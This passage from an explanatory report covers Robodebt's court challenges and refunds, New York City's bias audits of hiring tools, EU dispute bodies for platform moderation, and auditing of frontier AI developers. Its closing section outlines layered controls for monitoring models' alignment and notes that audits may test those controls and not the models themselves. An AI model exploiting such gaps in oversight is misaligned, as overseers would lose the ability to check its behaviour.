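They first sued for Madeleine Masterton, who had received a debt of $3,725 for a period when she was studying and working part time. Within a week of the filing in February 2019, Centrelink cut the debt to $603. It then recalculated the debt without averaging and found she owed nothing. The government argued that without a debt there was nothing left for the court to decide.

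The lawyers filed another case in June, for Deanna Amato, rather than rely on the earlier one alone. She had worked full time, then cut her hours to study and received student payments for six fortnights. Averaging put her income in those fortnights at almost four times the real figure and produced a debt of $3,215. Centrelink's letters had gone to an address she had left years before, so she first heard of the debt when the government took her tax refund of more than $1,700.

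Once Amato sued, Centrelink obtained her payslips from her employer, as it could have done at the start. It found that it had overpaid her by $1.48, waived that sum and returned her money. Documents released later showed that it had actually underpaid her by about $480. InnovationAus' *Centrelink folds in Robodebt case* reports an opposition politician's complaint that the government was trying to keep the scheme's legality out of court. But Amato could still claim interest on the refund the government had taken, which may have made her case harder to dispose of than Masterton's. She also wanted to continue, and had told her lawyers that she felt bad for the tens of thousands of people who lacked the help she had. Her wishes therefore did not conflict with the wider cause, unlike those of the clients in Bell's school cases.

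The lawsuits also made the government seek the legal advice it had avoided. Because of Masterton's case, government lawyers recommended asking for a senior opinion. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that the averaging was unlawful. In October, another lawyer advised that the government had no arguable defence against Amato.

On 19 November, about two weeks before Amato's hearing, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averages. Eight days later, the Federal Court declared her debt invalid, with both sides' agreement. The government had avoided a contested judgment, but the court attached reasons to its orders: the decision-maker had no evidence that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, and her own reports contradicted that assumption.

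### Why the legal aid office succeeded

| | Ombudsman | Tribunal members | Victoria Legal Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Could compel documents, but relied mainly on what the departments sent | The evidence in each appeal | Clients' papers and a pattern across many calls |
| Competence | Suspected a legal problem but took no outside advice | Some identified the legal error by March 2017 | Specialist lawyers, later joined by a barrister who had criticised the scheme |
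| Independence | Separate office, but let departments negotiate over its report | Ruled against the government repeatedly | Publicly funded, but acting for its clients |
| Power | Could recommend changes | Could set aside one debt at a time | Could put the government before a court |
| Reach | The whole scheme | Only people who appealed | Two clients directly, and everyone with a similar debt if they won |

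The legal aid office succeeded mainly because it could take the question to a court whose ruling would matter beyond one client. The scheme continued when officials misled the Ombudsman or ignored the tribunal, but they would have lost in public if they had failed to defend the Amato case. Better access to information does not explain the result, since the Ombudsman's office had seen the 2014 advice and could have demanded more. Competence does not explain it either, because Carney had reached the right answer two years before Masterton sued.

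The office also found a second client when the government erased the first one's debt. An individual tenant or welfare recipient can't do that, however good her lawyer is. Because the scheme used one fixed rule, Amato's win also helped people who had never heard of Victoria Legal Aid.

Besides the lawsuits, the government faced pressure from a Senate inquiry, from campaigners who had collected people's stories for years, and from a private law firm, Gordon Legal, which was preparing a class action. Browne and Brumby-Rendell themselves share the credit with these groups. The scheme's flaws were public by early 2017, but the lawyers did not sue until two years later. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

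### Refunds and new powers

The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the total number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. In 2020, the government announced that it would start repaying the money, and it settled the class action that November. NSW Courts' *Federal Court Labels Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme a “Massive… Stuff-Up”* puts the total benefit to victims at over $1.7 billion, a figure that includes more than new compensation.

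The class action succeeded, but it missed evidence that the Royal Commission, with its stronger powers, later found. Documents that the government had not handed over during the lawsuit showed that senior officials had known of the legal problem. Victims appealed against the settlement in 2024 to bring new claims, and a further settlement followed in 2025.

The scheme cost the government more than it saved. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.8 billion, but it saved about $406 million and spent about $971 million on running the scheme and winding it up.

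The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended strengthening the Ombudsman by giving department heads and staff a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help with investigations. It also recommended that departments be required to provide reasonable facilities when investigators enter their premises, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with departments. The Australian Government's *Government Response* (2023) accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

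These changes should improve access, but they don't let the Ombudsman order a department to stop, or make the office use the powers it already has. Two of the Royal Commission's other recommendations might help outsiders more. One was to publish important first-tier tribunal rulings, which would make it harder for a department to lose cases in private. The other was to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Publishing Robodebt's rule would have shown any welfare lawyer what was wrong with it. For a learned model, someone would also have to test how it treats different people.

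## Compulsory bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has forbidden employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must put a summary of the results on its website, where applicants, lawyers and reporters can read it.

### Which tools need an audit

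The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants or candidates for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) define narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

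Suppose one employer chooses interviewees by weighting a program's score at 40%, experience at 30% and a manager's opinion at 30%. That employer needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same program but weights the three factors equally does not. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employer needs an audit.

Most employers rent these tools from a vendor, but the employer must make sure an audit exists. The vendor may arrange it, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, own a stake in either, or have helped to build the tool. But the agency doesn't approve auditors, and employers pick and pay them, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

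Employers must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use a tool, and say which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of noncompliant use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no penalty for a bad audit result, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool whose audit shows a large gap between groups, though other laws still prohibit discrimination.

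### How the impact ratio works

The audit has to report a figure called the impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules illustrate it with an invented audit of a program that picks applicants for interviews. These are three of its seven racial and ethnic groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
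|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Native American | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. All three groups have ratios of at least 0.8. Local Law 144 itself sets no threshold.

Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of race and sex, and some of these groups are small. In the city's example, the program selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios based on so few people are unreliable, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example would let them omit every Native American applicant.

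Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

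### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. The audit would not reveal this fault if the app inflated everyone's scores equally.

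A low ratio can also mislead, since a sound test of a skill the job needs may still favour a group with more training in it. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law applies a better standard by judging any screening device on whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

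The audits also do not cover age or disability. In 2023 a tutoring company settled the EEOC's first case about biased hiring software. The agency had accused the company of automatically rejecting women over 55 and men over 60, a kind of bias that a Local Law 144 audit would not have measured.

Even for race and sex, the data are often poor. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8, and that another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if none of them advanced and 1.2 if all of them did.

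Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where everyone whose race or sex was missing belonged to one group. If those people were spread across groups in the same way as everyone else, 28% could have been below 0.8. The city doesn't let auditors infer the missing data.

Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data, even if they hire for different jobs. Suppose one employer advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another does the reverse. Each has a ratio of 0.5, but their pooled ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted some results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of a report's data came from the employer named on it.

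An auditor who lacks enough real data may use test data instead, and the city sets no standard for that data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. Some of these used scores from a random number generator, which will look fair no matter how the tool treats real applicants.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the bias audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers, and that only 11 employers had posted both. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

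We can't determine from these numbers how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use hiring software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, may have ignored the law, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden it. If only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean that nearly all of them complied, but if 300 did, almost none complied. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

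They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check how much weight an employer gave a tool's score.

More audits appeared later, though not many. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 audit reports from 31 organisations, including only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped a compulsory audit or stopped using the tool.

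### Who controls the data and the results

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that auditors working under the law had trouble getting the data they needed. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can also leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission. Some auditors worried that clients would use this freedom to pick flattering data.

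Several auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were above 0.8.

Selective publication could produce this pattern even if every auditor was honest. Suppose 40 of 100 audits find a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish only a quarter of those but all of the other 60. The public then sees 70 audits, of which only 10, or 14%, report a ratio below 0.8. An employer in New York can withhold an accurate report that is unfavorable, whereas a plant in Gujarat that wanted a clean report needed an auditor willing to report a false number.

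An employer's lawyers might recommend not publishing an audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the law could cost at most $547,500 a year, while publishing a low impact ratio could help the EEOC or a private plaintiff win a much larger sum. They also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

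The larger collection of audits has less favorable results. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which means many employers do publish bad results. However, each audit reports many ratios, and some are for groups so small that the ratio could fall below 0.8 by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. The auditors' accounts should also be read with some caution, because auditors would get more work if the city enforced the law strictly. But they have no obvious reason to invent clients who paid them and then published nothing.

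### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

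This is a re-check like the one in Gujarat, and it suggests that the city's reviewers missed most of what they were looking for. But the 17 are potential violations, and some might not be upheld at a hearing. The comparison also concerns what employers had posted, so it doesn't establish whether the ratios were correct or how many employers should have posted an audit and didn't.

The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but many never reached the agency. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. The agency also hadn't consulted the city's technology office about possible violations, but it agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That could help with null compliance,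 since an inspector who watches a recruiter use a tool can ask how much the score counts.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the agency more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale. The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and it is unclear whether the city has penalised anyone under it since.

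### What a rejected applicant can do with an audit

An applicant who finds the audit learns how often the tool favoured people of her race and sex, but not her own score, what lowered it, or whether a human would have chosen her. She may not find the audit at all. The students searching for audits clicked through an average of 19 pages and often failed to find one. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they collected explained enough for a job seeker to act on.

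A rejected applicant's other options are limited too. The city's rules don't require employers to offer an alternative to the tool, though DLA Piper describes a right to opt out, and by the time she has been rejected it is too late to ask for one. She can complain to the city that an employer has no audit, but the city asks for the tool's name and type, which the employer's notice doesn't have to include. The law gives her no right to sue over a missing audit.

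She can still sue for discrimination under other laws, and a low impact ratio might help her case. The employer could reply that the tool measures something the job requires, or that most of the data came from other companies. She would need a lawyer and probably a statistician. Federal help may also be harder to get because, Burrows reports, the Trump administration is attacking the legal doctrine that lets people challenge a practice for its unequal effects without proving intent to discriminate.

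Audits are more useful to an organisation that can compare many of them. Two members of Gerchick's team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which brings civil rights cases. The team spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits and released the data for anyone to use. An advocate could use such a collection to find a tool that does badly at several employers, and then look for people it rejected.

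### Arguments about cost and scope

Employers have reason to complain that they must pay every year to test software they didn't write, and then publish figures that may be used against them in court. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some have stopped using the tools, even though the city was hardly enforcing the law. Dropping the tools protects applicants only if the human recruiters who replace the software are less biased, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters.

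The tests themselves should be fairly cheap, since the calculations are mostly division and employers can share an audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their audit firm built to automate much of the work. The legal risk is harder to reduce. Lawmakers could promise not to use a published audit against the employer, which would encourage publication but take away one of the few uses an applicant has for the audit.

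Industry groups also lobbied over which tools the law should cover, according to Groves and colleagues, and the city narrowed its definition after the first round of public comments. Some limit may be justified, because a very broad law might require an audit of every spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. More employers would have to pay for audits, but an inspector could establish a violation just by finding such a tool that had not been audited.

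Only the vendor can inspect the model and compare results across all its customers, though vendors can argue that they shouldn't be responsible for the results because each employer sets its own cut-off score and makes its own decisions. A law could require vendors to test the model and employers to report whom they selected with it, although a city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would post them all in one place. Employers could then no longer quietly replace or remove a bad audit, but they could still choose not to submit one.

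## European bodies that take up users' complaints against platforms

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets social media users take disputes with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator. They can do this when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or leaves up a post that someone has reported. New York City's audit law, by contrast, lets a rejected job applicant read how a hiring tool treats people like her but gives her nobody who will look at her own case. Platforms rely heavily on automated classifiers, programs that judge whether a post breaks a rule, so many of the disputes under the DSA concern the output of an AI system.

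### How a photographer got a picture back

In December 2025 a photographer from Czechia complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. Both nipples were blurred, as Meta, Facebook's owner, requires. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, describes the case. The Centre, in Dublin, is one of the busiest certified bodies.

Users choose which body to take their complaint to. There were eleven by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), though they differ in the languages and kinds of dispute they accept. The Centre's forms are available in seven languages, not including Czech.

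Users can file a complaint for free or for a nominal fee, which the platform refunds if they win. If they lose, they don't have to cover the platform's expenses unless they acted in bad faith. The platform pays the body a reasonable fee, which can't exceed the body's costs, according to Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024).

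The Centre checks that a dispute falls within its scope, then asks the platform for the post and waits up to 30 days. Its reviewers compare the post with the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account. They don't need to know how the classifier works, or whether a program or a person made the decision. Anyone with the post and the rule can check the decision, much as anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could check a debt. But a reviewer who sees one post at a time can't tell whether the classifier removes art photographs too often.

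Some posts can be understood only in context. For example, a comment that looks like abuse may be quoting someone else's abuse to criticise it. In ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the dispute bodies ask platforms to supply the original post, the whole thread, the video that started it and the grounds for the decision. Platforms tend to send only the disputed item and say they are unsure whether data protection law lets them send more.

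In the photographer's case, the Centre recommended that Meta restore the picture and show it only to adults. Meta did so in March 2026, but it could have refused. Sullivan and colleagues explain that legislators made these decisions non-binding because experts feared that binding ones would in effect privatise the courts. Platforms only have to engage with the process in good faith. A user whose platform ignores a decision can still sue.

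### Winning because the platform sent nothing

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and about 12,400 were eligible. It decided 10,285 and found for the user in 88% of them. Most of those, 7,378, were default decisions, which the Centre can make when a platform doesn't send the content in time. It reviewed the content in only 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%.

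| What the platform did | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned | Decisions by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a post | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Left up a reported post | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspended an account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

The last figure is what remains after subtracting the other defaults from the total, so it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.

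When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content, the user wins by default. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, so nearly everyone who challenged a suspension won by default, whatever they had posted. These decisions give users almost no evidence of whether the platform was right because, like a captured checker's approvals, they come out the same way in every case.

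A platform that sends the Centre nothing loses the case but can ignore the decision. Courts also rule against defendants who don't appear, but claimants can enforce those default judgments, so defendants have a strong reason to appear.

Platforms that don't cooperate sometimes say they can't find the content. They also refuse many cases on the grounds that they acted on a user's "behaviour" rather than on anything she posted, which would put the dispute outside Article 21. The ODS Network accepts this argument for conduct such as spreading malware or breaking into accounts. It objects when platforms apply it to a user suspended for a series of forbidden posts, since a reviewer could check each post. The bodies have published some of the refusals, in which platforms cite the law but don't mention the post or the evidence.

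In October 2025 Appeals Centre Europe named YouTube the least cooperative platform. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that YouTube strongly disputed the findings because the Centre had not reviewed all the flagged content. But YouTube had not yet sent the Centre any content to review. The two have since finalised a data-sharing agreement. Even so, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) states that the Centre asked YouTube's owner, Google, for more than 850 items between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two.

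Other bodies have had similar trouble. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports from five of them. At User Rights, a German body where Eder and Russo work, 66% of decisions on restricted content were based on missing information because the platform had not supplied the post, as it should have. Austria's body reported that a complicated sign-up process for platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases.

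### How often platforms comply

User Rights has the most detailed figures on what happens after a decision. It received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. In 64.9% of the cases it measured, the platform in the end treated the content as User Rights thought it should. The rate was about 90% at TikTok and 13% at Meta. This measure also counts cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, and those could raise a platform's rate without the platform doing anything.

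User Rights also found that complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. The same legal right therefore helps TikTok users far more often than Facebook or Instagram users.

Many complaints succeed without a formal ruling. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision, as happened in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. An advocate who gets someone at the company to look again may therefore achieve more than one who wins a ruling.

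Appeals Centre Europe gets too little information to calculate how often platforms comply with its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases brought by three groups that monitor hate speech, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. It also ruled against TikTok over a news clip about the war in Ukraine that had an AI-generated voiceover, and the clip was still online in mid-April 2026.

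Only regulators and courts can force a platform to act. The DSA lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way the largest platforms can reduce the risks they create, so a regulator could take into account a platform's poor record of doing so. In November 2026 the European Commission published an outside study it had commissioned, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. The study concludes that the system works but depends partly on good-faith cooperation to be effective. It does not assess whether any platform has broken the law.

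The Commission has pushed harder on platforms' own complaint systems. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding on 30 November, over two and a half years after opening its case in April 2024. Meta has four months to let users reach its tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 they previously needed.

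### One dispute for about 1,900 internal appeals

Users complain far more often to the platforms themselves. Over two years, they contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, according to the Commission's count cited in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Platforms reversed about 30% of those decisions, or nearly 50 million.

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. If internal appeals continued at their average rate of about 82 million a year, the Centre received one dispute for every 1,900 appeals. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and other bodies take cases too. The Centre's caseload must be an even smaller share of all moderation decisions, since users contest only some of them.

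The dispute bodies could still help people who never use them if platforms corrected their classifiers after losing cases. Martin Husovec, a legal scholar whose research influenced the DSA, sees external review as a second opinion that gives platforms a reason to moderate better. But platforms can only learn from decisions that explain what went wrong with a particular post, which default decisions can't do.

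Organised groups make better use of a small number of cases than individual users do. The Slovak group digiQ complained about posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma, migrants and others. The platforms' filters had missed some of these posts, and the platforms had never assessed others. The Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review. Together, the complaints suggest that the platforms handle hate speech in Slovak badly, whereas one user's complaint might point only to a single mistake. Organising complaints in this way is close to the remedy Galanter proposed for one-shotters. The groups also collect the results as evidence for regulators.

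### Free complaints and competing bodies

Google, Meta and TikTok were among the platforms that warned in late 2025 of inconsistency, abuse and rising costs in the EU's content-dispute system, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). They gave the warning through the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which technology companies set up. Sullivan and colleagues, drawing on their experience with the partnership's working group on these disputes, blame the fees.

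Their argument starts with a laboratory experiment that Husovec ran with Lenka Fiala in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and adding an outside body to hear disputes made the platform's decisions more accurate. But complainants in the experiment paid a significant fee, refunded only if they won, and the body's decisions were binding. Under the DSA, decisions are non-binding and any fee for complainants is optional and nominal.

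Competition among the bodies then ended fees for users, since they can always choose a free one. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, Italy's body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator removed its body's fee of about €10 in March 2026.

A simple calculation shows what a refundable fee does. Suppose a user would value getting her post back at €20, and p is her chance of winning. If decisions are binding and the fee is €10, complaining is worth it when

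20p > 10(1 − p)

so she complains only if her chance of winning is above one in three. If complaining is free and takes no time, she may as well complain even with a 1% chance. The fee therefore screens out weak complaints, as Sullivan and colleagues want.

But this works much less well if the platform can ignore the decision. Suppose it restores only one in ten of the posts it is told to restore. Winning is then worth €2 on average plus the refund, and the condition becomes 2p > 10(1 − p). She would complain only if her chance of winning were above 83%, so the fee would put off many people with good cases. A fee like the one in the experiment makes more sense if platforms also have to comply.

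Free complaints could also affect how the bodies decide. A body earns a fee for each case and users choose where to go, so it might attract more business by finding for users more often. Here the complainant chooses the forum, whereas in securities arbitration the firms were better at choosing. The DSA does forbid tying reviewers' pay to the outcome of a case. The law firm Freshfields notes that fees can't exceed a body's actual costs, though it is unclear how regulators and courts will treat bodies that clearly aim to make money. This cap limits the profit in taking more cases, but a body that only covers its costs may still want to grow.

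Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish body that opened in September, announced that platforms will pay the costs of decisions that go against them. If it collects nothing when the platform wins, it has a direct financial reason to rule for users. That reason is weaker under the usual arrangement, where the platform pays whatever the outcome.

The published results don't show whether the bodies favour users. User Rights disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of the cases where it carried out a full legal review, compared with 59% for Appeals Centre Europe's reviews, but the two may receive different kinds of disputes. The Centre rejected 69% of the complaints it reviewed about misinformation that platforms had left up, which suggests that it isn't only trying to please complainants.

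The Centre's overturn rate has since risen to 74% for the year to September 2026. We would expect this rise if the Centre were ruling for users to attract more of them, but clearer cases would have the same effect. Scams became the largest source of eligible disputes from April, and the Centre found that 86% of more than 1,000 suspected scams broke the platform's rules, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. The 74% is not an error rate for all platform decisions, since people mostly complain about decisions that look wrong to them.

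Gujarat's method would be a better test. A regulator could send a random sample of decided cases to a second body without revealing the first result. If one body consistently found for users more often than others did on the same posts, that would be good evidence that it favours users. The regulator could not test default decisions this way, because there is no post to send.

### Meta's Oversight Board

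Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, used to run the Board's administration. These ties to Meta are a fair reason to ask about the Centre's independence, though it has publicly criticised Meta for withholding evidence. In disputes over posts that platforms had left up, it also overturned Instagram's decisions more often than TikTok's or YouTube's.

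The trust pays the Board's members, so Meta can't simply stop a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. This protects them better than Gujarat's auditors were protected when plants could replace them. But a trust eventually runs out of money, and the Board depends on Meta to provide more.

The Oversight Board chooses a small number of cases that raise wider questions, so an ordinary user who appeals to it will almost certainly never get a ruling. If it takes her case, Meta must carry out the decision on her post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or enforcement. Meta may decline these recommendations but must respond to them publicly, and the Board records what Meta does with each one.

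One change to a rule or a classifier can affect millions of posts, so the Board may help many more people through its recommendations than through its rulings. The Centre, by contrast, decides thousands of disputes without commenting on general policy. A high rate of adoption by Meta may be weak evidence of the Board's influence, however, because a board that wants its advice followed can recommend things that Meta was already willing to do.

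### Who can act for users of AI systems

None of these bodies would help a tenant who got bad legal advice from a chatbot. Article 21 of the DSA covers online platforms' decisions about what users post, not whether an AI system's answer is right. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules in August 2026, but as a very large search engine rather than an online platform.

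The AI Act offers two other routes, a right to complain and a right to an explanation. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the act can complain, so a consumer group doesn't have to find an injured client first. The market surveillance authority has to take complaints into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to compensation or a new decision. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers many high-risk tools for hiring and for assessing benefit claims.

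Under the act's original timetable, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. A delay would make the right to an explanation less useful, because an employer without good records may be unable to explain much.

Consumer groups can also go to court. The Representative Actions Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since June 2023, lets approved organisations sue traders on behalf of consumers to stop a practice or obtain redress. Such a case can rely on the AI Act, among other laws. Consumers don't each need to hire a lawyer, and the court's ruling binds the company, unlike a dispute body's decision.

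Each country decides whether consumers must sign up to a claim for redress or are included unless they opt out. This choice matters a great deal when losses are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty AI service costs each of a million people €20. If 1% sign up, the company faces a claim for €200,000, but if everyone is included and few opt out, the claim is for nearly €20 million. The Netherlands includes people by default and lets groups form quickly to bring a claim. ECIPE (2025), a think tank, cites this low threshold as one reason collective actions are so common there, and finds that cases about data privacy and digital services have risen significantly across the countries it studied. People who are included by default haven't chosen the group that speaks for them, so they may face the conflict that Bell saw in the school cases.

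The directive protects people as consumers dealing with traders, so it leaves out many of the people most affected by automated decisions. A welfare recipient disputing a debt with a government department generally couldn't use it, and a job applicant rejected by hiring software probably couldn't either. They would need a lawyer, a union or a discrimination claim under other laws.

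## Outside auditors for the largest AI developers

Consumer groups and dispute bodies mostly act after something has gone wrong. An outside auditor could examine an AI system's developer before anything goes wrong. In 2026 the White House and three American states each took up this idea for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The audits have barely begun, so for now they can only be judged by their terms and by how similar arrangements have worked elsewhere.

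### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

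- The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

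On this account the auditor examines the controls more than the models. A bank's auditor might confirm that two people sign every large payment without asking whether the payments are wise. A developer's monitoring could likewise work as designed and still check for the wrong things. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the job differently, as assessing whether the AI systems work as their designers intended. That would mean testing the models themselves. The two jobs need different skills and access, and a company that wanted an easy audit could choose the narrower one.

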